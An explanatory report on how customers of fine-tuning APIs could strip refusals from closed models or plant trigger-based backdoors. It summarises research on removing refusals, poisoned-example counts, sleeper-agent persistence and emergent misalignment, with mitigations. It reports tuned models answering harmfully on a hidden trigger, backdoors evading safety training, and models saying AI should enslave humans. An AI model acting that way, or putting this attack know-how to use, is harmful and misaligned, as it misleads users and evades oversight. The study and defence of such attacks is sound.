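# Customers of fine-tuning APIs as attackers who could backdoor closed AI models

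## What a fine-tuning customer controls, and who still has access

A fine-tuning API lets a customer upload examples, pay an AI company to train one of its models further on them, and use the result without receiving the model itself. Businesses use these services to teach a model a house style, a file format or the vocabulary of a field such as medicine or law. An attacker can use the same service to change how a commercial model behaves, because the customer chooses the training examples and the provider has to notice any harm in material it did not write.

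The models in question are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, runs on its provider's own servers, and the provider does not let anyone download it. An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, has weights that anyone can download and change.

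Before releasing a model, a provider gives it safety training, which makes it refuse harmful requests. A customer can then fine-tune this base model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. This produces a separate tuned model with its own ID, and other customers who call the base model still get it unchanged. A malicious customer therefore cannot corrupt GPT-4.1 for everyone, and can harm only people who use the tuned model, directly or through an application built on it.

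An attacker may only want a model that no longer refuses requests. A backdoor is more elaborate. It is behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the tuned model can answer normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger may see nothing wrong. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples, and a careless customer can cause it accidentally. In covert malicious fine-tuning, the training is harmful but each example looks harmless, so someone who reviews the examples one at a time will not detect the harm.

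### From upload to application

A fine-tuning job begins with a file in which each line is one example, usually a prompt and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, and OpenAI reports improvements from as few as 50 to 100. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, has the same minimum but warns that 10 examples are too few to influence a model noticeably, and advises using hundreds or thousands. It accepts files of up to 512 megabytes. Staff could not read through many files of that size, so checks on the data have to be largely automatic.

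Data screening is the provider's check of the uploaded examples before training. According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to a second kind of tuning, this check happens when the customer starts a job, after the upload. A file that passes can be used for further jobs without another delay. Microsoft also checks the file's format at upload, which is separate from checking whether its content is safe.

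Training then takes minutes to hours on Microsoft's service. After each epoch, or full pass through the customer's examples, the service saves a checkpoint, which is a working copy of the model at that point. OpenAI keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs for the customer to use. During training, customers see some measurements, mainly of how well the model predicts the uploaded answers. They can compare checkpoints and choose the one they prefer. They can also fine-tune a tuned model again, so one model can go through several rounds of training.

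The provider then runs a post-tuning test, checking the tuned model's answers before serving it. OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. If a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI puts the checkpoint through its normal safety screening before the customer can use it. Microsoft also withholds a paused job's checkpoint until its safety evaluations are complete.

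In the last stage, serving, the customer calls the tuned model by its ID, as it would a base model, and can connect it to a website, a support desk or an internal tool. The people who use these may not know that the model differs from the standard one. Microsoft charges an hourly hosting fee while a tuned model is deployed, except on a tier meant for testing candidate models, and deletes a deployment after 15 days without calls. The tuned model itself is kept, and the customer can deploy it again at any time. A backdoored model could therefore stay in storage, at no cost, long after its training.

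### What the training does

Most customers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they supply the answers. For N uploaded examples, each with a prompt x and an answer y, the training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −log p(y₁ | x₁) − log p(y₂ | x₂) − … − log p(y_N | x_N)

Here θ stands for the weights, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the answer y given the prompt x. An answer's term is small if the model already assigns it a high probability. A probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6. Since a model generates an answer token by token, the term for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so an answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, contributes about 10.5. Training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the total, which makes the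 customer's answers more probable after the customer's prompts.

This sum includes only the uploaded examples. No term in it rewards the model for keeping the refusals it learned in safety training, and any change in its behaviour on other prompts is a side effect. A provider could add examples of its own to the sum.

The probabilities are also conditional on the prompt. If a customer's examples give one kind of answer in one situation and another kind elsewhere, a model that has learned the distinction gets a lower sum than one that has not. Honest customers rely on this, for instance when they want French answers to French questions and English answers to English ones. A backdoor uses the same mechanism for a distinction that its author keeps secret. Providers therefore can't easily prevent backdoors by changing the training method, because a method that couldn't learn conditional behaviour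 would be of little use.

The service need not adjust all of a model's weights. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In place of a large table of numbers W, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, tuning a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. (The 16 is an illustration; Microsoft does not give the size it uses.) Training fewer numbers is cheaper but does not by itself prevent harmful changes, because the addition affects the model's calculations on every prompt.

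In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes graders that compare an answer with a reference text, have another language model score it, or run the customer's own Python code, without network access and for at most two minutes. Customers can combine several graders in one formula.

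With reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider has to check the grader as well as the training file. A supervised file shows what the customer wants the model to say, but each example in a reinforcement file ends with the user's message, and the desired behaviour is at least partly defined in the grader. Reinforcement can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and OpenAI tells customers that it won't work if the model never succeeds at the task. An attacker who wants behaviour that the base model never shows would first have to introduce it by other means.

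Some models also allow preference tuning, in which the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each. Microsoft offered it in May 2026 for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

### The customer's choices and the provider's powers

The training examples are by far the most important thing the customer controls. The base model, chosen from the provider's list, and the training method come next. There are few other settings. On Microsoft's service, a customer can set the number of epochs, the batch size (how many examples go into one update of the weights), a multiplier for the size of each update, and a seed that makes a job roughly repeatable, all of which have automatic defaults. A customer using reinforcement fine-tuning also writes the grader and can decide how much computation the model spends exploring different answers.

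Cost is hardly an obstacle. Microsoft listed a starting price of $1.70 per million input tokens for its hosted service. At that rate, training on a thousand 500-token examples for three passes would cost less than three dollars. Reinforcement tuning is more expensive because the model must generate many answers and the grader must score them. Microsoft automatically pauses such a job when its cost reaches $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit.

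The provider keeps the model's weights, including the tuned ones. A customer cannot inspect them or run the tuned model on a private machine, and every request passes through servers that the provider can monitor. OpenAI stores responses from its main interface for 30 days by default. The provider can also refuse a job, block a tuned model, close an account or retire the base model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it reserves the right in *Deprecations*, its list of retirements, to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

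Only the provider can examine the training data, the base model and the tuned model together, in what is called a fine-tuning audit. An outsider who uses the tuned model through an application sees only its answers.

Two rates describe how well any of these checks works. The detection rate is the share of malicious jobs the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent jobs it wrongly flags, which matters a lot because almost all customers are presumably innocent. Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 are malicious. A check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 100 innocent ones. Someone would then have to review the flagged jobs to tell them apart, or turn away paying customers.

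### Between writing prompts and holding the weights

A fine-tuning customer has more control over a model than someone who can only send it text, but much less than someone who has the weights.

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | How long the change lasts | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer | The text that the model reads | As long as that text is in front of the model | Filter and log requests, refuse them, close the account |
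| Fine-tuning customer | The behaviour of a separate tuned version, through examples or a grader | Until someone deletes the tuned model or the provider stops serving it | All of the above, and also screen the data, test the tuned model, audit the job and block the result |
| Holder of the weights | Every parameter, by any method | Indefinitely | Very little, once copies exist |

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning matters most for backdoors. A prompt writer can tell a model to behave differently when some cue appears, but the instruction has to be in the prompt each time, where the application's developer or the provider may read it. Fine-tuning puts the behaviour in the weights, so the model can respond to the cue even when the application's prompt is ordinary and contains no such instruction.

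A fine-tuning customer can use only the training methods the provider offers and has to show the provider every training example. Someone who holds the weights can invent a new training objective, look at the model's internal activity, edit individual parameters and test the result as often as necessary with nobody watching. Microsoft's products show a smaller version of this difference. The company sells a second form of tuning in which customers bring their own computing capacity and can adjust more settings, but it does not offer OpenAI's models this way.

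Fine-tuning access is therefore useful to an attacker mainly when the target is a closed model or an application that depends on one. An attacker can fine-tune an open-weight model without going through the provider.

### Who can still start a job

Until the spring of 2026, a new customer could sign up with OpenAI and start fine-tuning without approval. OpenAI has been ending this access in stages. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to create one since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it also blocked organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

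The choice of models has shrunk too. By June 2026, OpenAI listed only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised tuning, and only o4-mini for reinforcement tuning. In April it had scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano, along with their tuned versions, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. If it kept to that schedule, OpenAI has had no model available for reinforcement tuning since then, and customers can train only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

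Customers also have limited time to use their tuned models. OpenAI lets a tuned model run for as long as its base model does. In October it announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would leave the API on 14 January 2027, and it confirms that tuned versions follow the same schedule. A customer who starts a job on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the resulting model. OpenAI gave three months' notice, half its stated minimum for generally available models. Developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but OpenAI does not state whether that extends to tuned models.

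Microsoft is moving more slowly. In February 2026 it said that from April it would be the only provider of tuning for gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and that hundreds of customers had sent trillions of tokens through tuned versions of them (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft's June schedule gives later dates than that announcement. Existing customers can keep training the GPT-4.1 models until at least 14 April 2027 and can use the tuned models until 14 October 2027. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which the June schedule put in October 2026.

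| Provider and model | Closed to new customers | End of new jobs for existing customers | Tuned models stop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 7 May 2026 | 6 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | 7 May 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Microsoft: GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 14 October 2026 | No earlier than 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
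| Microsoft: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 at the latest | No earlier than 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| Microsoft: o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | No earlier than 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

Microsoft limits ordinary use of a model that is being retired to existing customers, which it identifies by subscription, the billing unit of its cloud. A subscription qualifies only if it has deployed that exact version of the model before, so a new subscription opened by the same organisation does not qualify. If Microsoft applies the same rule to fine-tuning, an attacker cannot gain access by opening a new account. The attacker would have to be a customer who already has access, an employee or contractor of such a customer, or an intruder who takes over one of their accounts. Excluding new customers does not affect models that have already been tuned, so a model backdoored in early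 2026 could still be running on Microsoft's servers in the autumn of 2027.

Most of these models are old. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI recommends replacing it with GPT-6 Luna, which is also its recommended replacement for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The most capable closed model on Microsoft's tuning list is GPT-5, which is available only for reinforcement tuning. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that this had become generally available but "gated". It admits customers by invitation, so an attacker would have to pass as a customer whom Microsoft's sales staff wanted to enrol.

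Microsoft also tunes open-weight models on its servers, and in early 2026 it added Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and two smaller models (Microsoft, 2026). This is at most a convenience for an attacker, since anyone can download those models and train them without a provider's checks. Microsoft resells Anthropic's closed Claude models but did not list any of them for tuning in May 2026.

Other providers may not follow OpenAI's withdrawal. During 2024 and 2025, Google sold supervised tuning of its closed Gemini models through its cloud service Vertex AI, and Amazon sold tuning of its own Nova models and one small Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, through its service Bedrock. The French company Mistral also opened a fine-tuning API in 2024, partly for models whose weights it had already published. These offers may have changed since, as OpenAI's did within a few months.

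### Passing a tuned model to someone else

A backdoored model is of little use to an attacker who can run it only in a private account. It becomes dangerous when other people rely on it, either because the attacker offers them an application built on it or because another organisation takes over the tuned model and serves it.

Microsoft allows such a handover. A customer can deploy a tuned model in a different subscription or in a different tenant, Microsoft's term for one organisation's separate area of its cloud. Moving a model between tenants requires an account with contributor rights in both and an access token from each. An attacker therefore cannot put a model into another organisation's account unless that organisation has granted those rights, as it might to a contractor hired to tune a model. OpenAI's guide to supervised tuning describes no comparable transfer.

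Large organisations have an ordinary reason to separate training a model from serving it. Microsoft recommends that a "hub" do all the training and "spokes", possibly in other tenants, serve the finished models, to protect raw data and keep control in one place. The team running an application may therefore never have seen the examples its model was trained on. Within a single tenant, customers can also copy a checkpoint to another subscription and train it further there. Microsoft notes that deleting the source model does not affect the copy, so an organisation that discovers a backdoor has to find every copy and every later model trained from one.

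## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and creates backdoors

An attacker can fine-tune a model to stop refusing their harmful requests, or to behave normally until a trigger appears. The second kind of model, which has a backdoor, can harm other people, who have no reason to distrust it. Removing refusals is easier, and honest customers sometimes do it by accident.

### Ten examples for twenty cents

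In 2023, soon after OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the customer API to tune the model on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They tested the model before and after tuning on 330 other harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8% to 88.8% with ten training examples and to 91.8% with 100. For the open-weight model Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with fifty.

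Ten examples cannot teach a model how to answer 330 unrelated requests, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must already have had the knowledge. Fine-tuning removed whatever had kept the model from using it.

These figures describe OpenAI's service in 2023. By June 2026 OpenAI no longer listed GPT-3.5 Turbo for tuning, and it tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers before serving them. But the problem persisted in other models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could still make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with requests for help with serious crimes.

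OpenAI has since begun to close its fine-tuning service. Tessl, which sells tools for reviewing AI-written code, attributes this to newer models needing less fine-tuning. If so, attacks may have played no part. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still explains to customers how to tune Gemini. The 2025 result predates the general release of GPT-5 tuning on Microsoft's service, so it is not direct evidence about that model.

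### Why a small update is enough

The probability of a whole harmful answer h to a request x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ | x, h₁) × p(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Safety training can make harmful answers rare just by making a model unlikely to begin complying. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer half the time once it has begun to comply. If it begins to comply once in a thousand attempts, 0.05% of its answers are harmful. If further training raises the chance of a compliant opening to 90%, 45% of its answers are harmful, even though a compliant opening is no more likely to lead to a harmful answer than before.

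Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that models released in 2023 and 2024 worked roughly like this. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the same 330 requests with one of two stock phrases. A version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to open with an apology and a refusal. The probabilities that the two versions assigned to each token of a harmful answer differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that.

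Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer. People who write examples of good behaviour don't write answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever starts a harmful answer, so the training rarely penalises what would follow.

Harmful fine-tuning acts on the same few tokens at the start of a response. In a harmful example, the model assigns the lowest probability to the first words of compliance, so those words add most to the training loss and tend to change the weights most. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

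They tested their explanation by protecting the opening tokens during training. Their method multiplies each token's push on the weights by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = log p_base − log p_tuned

Here p_base and p_tuned are the probabilities that the base model and the tuned model assign to that token, and β sets how strictly the method holds the tuned model to the base model. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1, as in ordinary training. If tuning has made a token ten times as probable, the push falls to 2% of its normal size with β = 2, but only to 89% with β = 0.1. The researchers used higher values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

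With this protection, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, compared with 88.9% without it. Training for ordinary tasks still worked, but the model scored 50.1 instead of 51.7 on summarising conversations, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A provider that runs the training itself could use a method like this on every job, and customers couldn't switch it off.

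The first few tokens are probably only part of the explanation. The same researchers trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening to its answer. It resisted several prompt-only attacks, but harmful fine-tuning still worked on it, although less well in several cases.

Other researchers look for the weakness in the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which reviews these explanations, mentions the idea that a safety-trained model sits in a "safe basin", a region of weight settings that further training can push it out of. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites a finding that changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that the cause is damage to a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests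 towards refusals.

These accounts can all be true. In each, safety training adds something small that controls the model's abilities without removing them. Repairs might therefore take little computation too. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the structure behind refusals from the base model's weights into the tuned model's, with no further training. Providers of closed models hold both sets of weights, so they could try this.

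Restricting how many weights a job can change seems to offer little protection. LoRA, the economical method that Microsoft uses, trains only a small number of weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that after harmful tuning with LoRA, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave in to 72% to 79% of attacks, depending on the test. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost its refusals.

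### How honest customers lose refusals by accident

Most business data consists of requests that the model should fulfil. Training on each example makes the model slightly more likely to begin its response helpfully, and none of the examples show when to refuse.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers can weaken a model's refusals. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo harmful requests and measured the share of its answers that received the worst grade. That share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, a public dataset, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after fine-tuning on Dolly, another public dataset. The damage was much smaller than after deliberate attacks, but a company that tunes a model for its own customers may not think to look for it.

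The damage varies a lot with the task and the model. In the 2024 experiments, tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Tuning it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and tuning it on school mathematics raised it to only 3.3%. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, tuned on the same three tasks, started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%.

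*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) gives one reason for the variation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary examples, but became more harmful after fine-tuning on harmless answers to requests it had been inclined to refuse. The stronger that inclination, the more harmful it became. The damage depended on whether the training reversed a refusal, even a mistaken one. By that logic, a hospital or a computer security firm, whose legitimate questions can sound alarming, runs a greater risk of weakening a model's refusals than a shop that wants its product descriptions in a certain style.

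Some of the measured damage to safety may not be real. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers incoherent, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that automatic judgements of safety are unreliable on such text. A grader may then record a change in safety when the model has instead become worse at answering questions in general.

The provider can reduce the damage by adding examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the share of answers given the worst grade fell from 91.8% to 23.0% after the 100-example attack, and from 31.8% to about 20% after harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca. In both cases the model was still clearly less safe than before the customer's training.

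Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, so weakened refusals do not prove that the customer meant harm. This makes it harder for a provider to identify attackers. A backdoor is better evidence of intent, because ordinary business data rarely pairs a hidden cue with misbehaviour.

### How a model learns a trigger

To create a backdoor, an attacker needs training examples that contain a trigger and show the unwanted behaviour, as well as examples without the trigger that show normal behaviour. Ordinary training on these examples is enough to install the backdoor.

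A harmless case shows why. Suppose a file has 1,000 examples, and in 100 of them the question contains a certain cue and the answer is in German. The other answers are in English. A model that ignores the cue cannot know which language to use. The best it can do is to give German a probability of 0.1 every time, and its average contribution to the training sum from the choice of language is then

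−(0.1 × log 0.1 + 0.9 × log 0.9) ≈ 0.33

Over 1,000 examples, that adds up to about 325. A model that uses the cue can choose the right language almost every time and bring the figure close to zero. Training therefore adjusts the weights until the answer depends on the cue. Experiments on new questions confirm that models learn the cue, which is the simplest thing the questions with German answers have in common, although a model could in principle memorise those questions individually. The arithmetic is the same if the two kinds of answer are harmful and safe instead of German and English.

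The model still behaves normally without the trigger because the training examples that lack it mostly show what the model already does. Their answers are already probable, so training on them changes the weights very little. If the unwanted behaviour started to spread to ordinary prompts, those answers would become less probable, and training on them would counteract the spread.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that three backdoored models answered harmfully, with and without the trigger.

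| Study | Model | Who controlled the training | Before tuning | After tuning, no trigger | After tuning, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI, through its customer API | 1.8% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | The researchers | 1.5% | 7.6% | 90.9% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | The researchers | 1.8% | 2.0% | 82.3% |

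A tester who didn't know the trigger would have gotten harmful answers to only 4.2% of harmful requests from the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, a lower rate than after innocent tuning on Alpaca. Even with the trigger, the backdoored model gave harmful answers less often than the version tuned on openly harmful examples, which gave them 91.8% of the time.

Adding refusals to the customer's file should work less well against a backdoor than against openly harmful tuning. The provider doesn't know the trigger, so its added examples lack it, and a backdoored model can fit them perfectly and still misbehave when the trigger appears. Protecting the opening tokens doesn't require knowing the trigger. In the 2024 experiments, it reduced the rate of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger from 90.9% to 10.9% for Llama and from 82.3% to 1.9% for Gemma.

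### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

A poisoned example is one that an attacker adds to training data to create a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that adding more clean data mostly does not stop a fixed number of poisoned examples from working. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

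Their best-known result concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 of these documents, the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

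We can infer little from that number about customers of a fine-tuning API. They start with a model that has already been pretrained, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than abandoning refusals when a trigger appears.

The fine-tuning experiments come closer to an attack through a fine-tuning API, although the researchers could train their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as they liked. They trained it to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One backdoored model that they examined closely complied with harmful requests in 96% of cases with the trigger, never without it, and in 7% of cases with a similar-looking but wrong trigger.

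The backdoored model and a comparison model tuned without poisoned data both lost some ability and became more cautious, so neither change would have singled out the backdoored one. On a set of easy science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, the comparison model 50% and the backdoored model 75%. The original refused 6% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, the comparison model 29% and the backdoored model 39%.

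They then repeated the work through OpenAI's customer API with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a harmless version, the trigger made the model answer in German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, whether the file held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest file, that is less than 0.1% of the data. Some large jobs were too expensive to repeat, so those figures are less certain. The smallest file needed between 20 and 90 poisoned examples, depending on one training setting.

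A formula that they fitted to the German experiments shows how weakly the size of the file matters. With n examples in total, of which k are poisoned, the trigger's success rate is about

(2/n)^(0.9^k)

By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples to reach any given success rate. The researchers warn against relying on the formula far outside the range they tested, because others might fit the results equally well.

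The training sum may explain this. Once the model predicts the clean answers well, they barely change the weights, so adding more of them has little effect. The poisoned answers keep changing the weights until the model has learned them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack depends on the number of successive updates that include poisoned examples, but they leave the question open.

GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests when given the trigger. The researchers could not say why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. OpenAI might use a different training method or settings, or the size of the model might matter.

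A customer who writes the whole training file can include as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs. The small number required matters more for concealment, because a few poisoned examples can be hidden in a large file of honest work. The small number also means that the attacker need not be the customer. Souly and colleagues counted contractors who supply fine-tuning data among the possible attackers. A contractor who wrote a hundred examples for an honest company could conceivably plant a backdoor in the model that the company pays to fine-tune.

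### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known study of this question is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The team built backdoors into some of Anthropic's Claude models. One backdoor made a model insert security flaws into the code it wrote, and another made it answer with a hostile phrase. The team then gave the models the usual kinds of safety training to see whether the behaviour would go away.

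The backdoor often survived attempts to remove it, particularly in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues note that further supervised training on good answers worked best, especially on smaller models. Searching for prompts that brought out the hostile behaviour and training the model against it could backfire, because it taught models to recognise the exact trigger more reliably and so hide the behaviour better.

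Hubinger's team had full control of the training and tried to build backdoors that would last. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues made through OpenAI's API were more fragile. They further tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that switched to German when triggered, using German questions with English answers. After 100 such examples, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time, though it never stopped working entirely. They think OpenAI's service probably trains only a small set of weights, which may make a backdoor easier to remove. They also knew which behaviour to correct, but a provider facing an unknown backdoor would not.

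Training on clean data unrelated to the backdoor removes it much more slowly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a backdoor planted at the start of tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 further clean examples, far more than most customers would upload. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that backdoors in software-writing models can survive a developer's later training, and that an attacker with full control can make them more durable.

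A backdoor's durability matters less to an attacker who uses a fine-tuning API than to one who poisons a model early in its development. An early backdoor has to survive a great deal of further training by the developer. The API customer's training usually comes last, and the provider then serves the model unchanged. The customer's backdoor faces further training only if whoever takes over the model tunes it again, or if the provider adds safety training after each job. The results with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest that this safety training could weaken simple backdoors if it happened to cover the right behaviour.

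### What attackers lack when they use an API

All the API backdoors described here with measured success rates were in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They show that a customer can create a backdoor using only uploaded examples and the provider's standard training, but not how easy this would be in a current model or under a provider's current checks.

An attacker with an API also cannot copy everything the researchers did. Hubinger's team could train hidden reasoning directly, and Zhan and colleagues could refine an existing backdoor before releasing the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues could change only one setting in OpenAI's service, the number of passes through the data. Customers have gained a few more settings since, but they still cannot add a term to the loss function that rewards the backdoor's durability. They can judge how firmly the backdoor has taken hold only by prompting the tuned model with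 and without the trigger.

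## Emergent misalignment in customer-tuned models

Unlike a conventional backdoor, emergent misalignment makes a tuned model misbehave in ways that none of its training examples showed. Researchers discovered this by accident in models that customers could tune through OpenAI's API.

### Six thousand answers with flawed code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published the finding in February 2025 in a paper called *Emergent Misalignment*. They had been studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the training data mentioned the flaws. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, the tuned model answered 15. It rated its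 alignment, meaning how well its values matched human ones, at 40. These ratings made the researchers wonder whether something was wrong with the model beyond its code.

*Emergent Misalignment* reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly and what to do when bored. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. Before tuning, the model almost never gave such answers. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, while others praised Nazis or suggested a dangerous dose of medicine as a cure for boredom. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less often, and GPT-4o mini did so only when the researchers asked it for code. According to Nolan (2025), in *Researchers trained AI models to write flawed code*, GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the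 strongest effect in the study. Evans later reported substantially higher rates for GPT-4.1 in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*.

The team trained several comparison models to find the cause. A model tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Another model, tuned to comply with harmful requests, rarely gave malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave malicious answers to innocent questions but still refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe. Its fault therefore differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues produced with ten examples.

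The most informative comparison used a second training file with the same flawed code but different requests. In this file, the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. The model trained on it showed almost no misalignment, so the flawed code alone can't explain the first model's hostility. The difference lay in what the code implied about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in the second file but slipping a vulnerability to a trusting novice in the first.

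But the teaching request does not make the data entirely safe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4.1 on the same teaching file. The tuned model answered the standard questions normally, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions were reworded to resemble the teaching requests. Models tuned on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

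### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Betley's team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its broad misalignment, including hostility on other subjects, also appeared only with the trigger. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API.

A model can also learn to misbehave on a cue that nobody planned. In the original study, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions looked like coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues later tested a proposed remedy, mixing ordinary helpful conversation into the insecure code used for training. This mostly confined the misbehaviour to settings that resembled the insecure code. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, but the rates reached 25.0% and 43.3%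 when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format.

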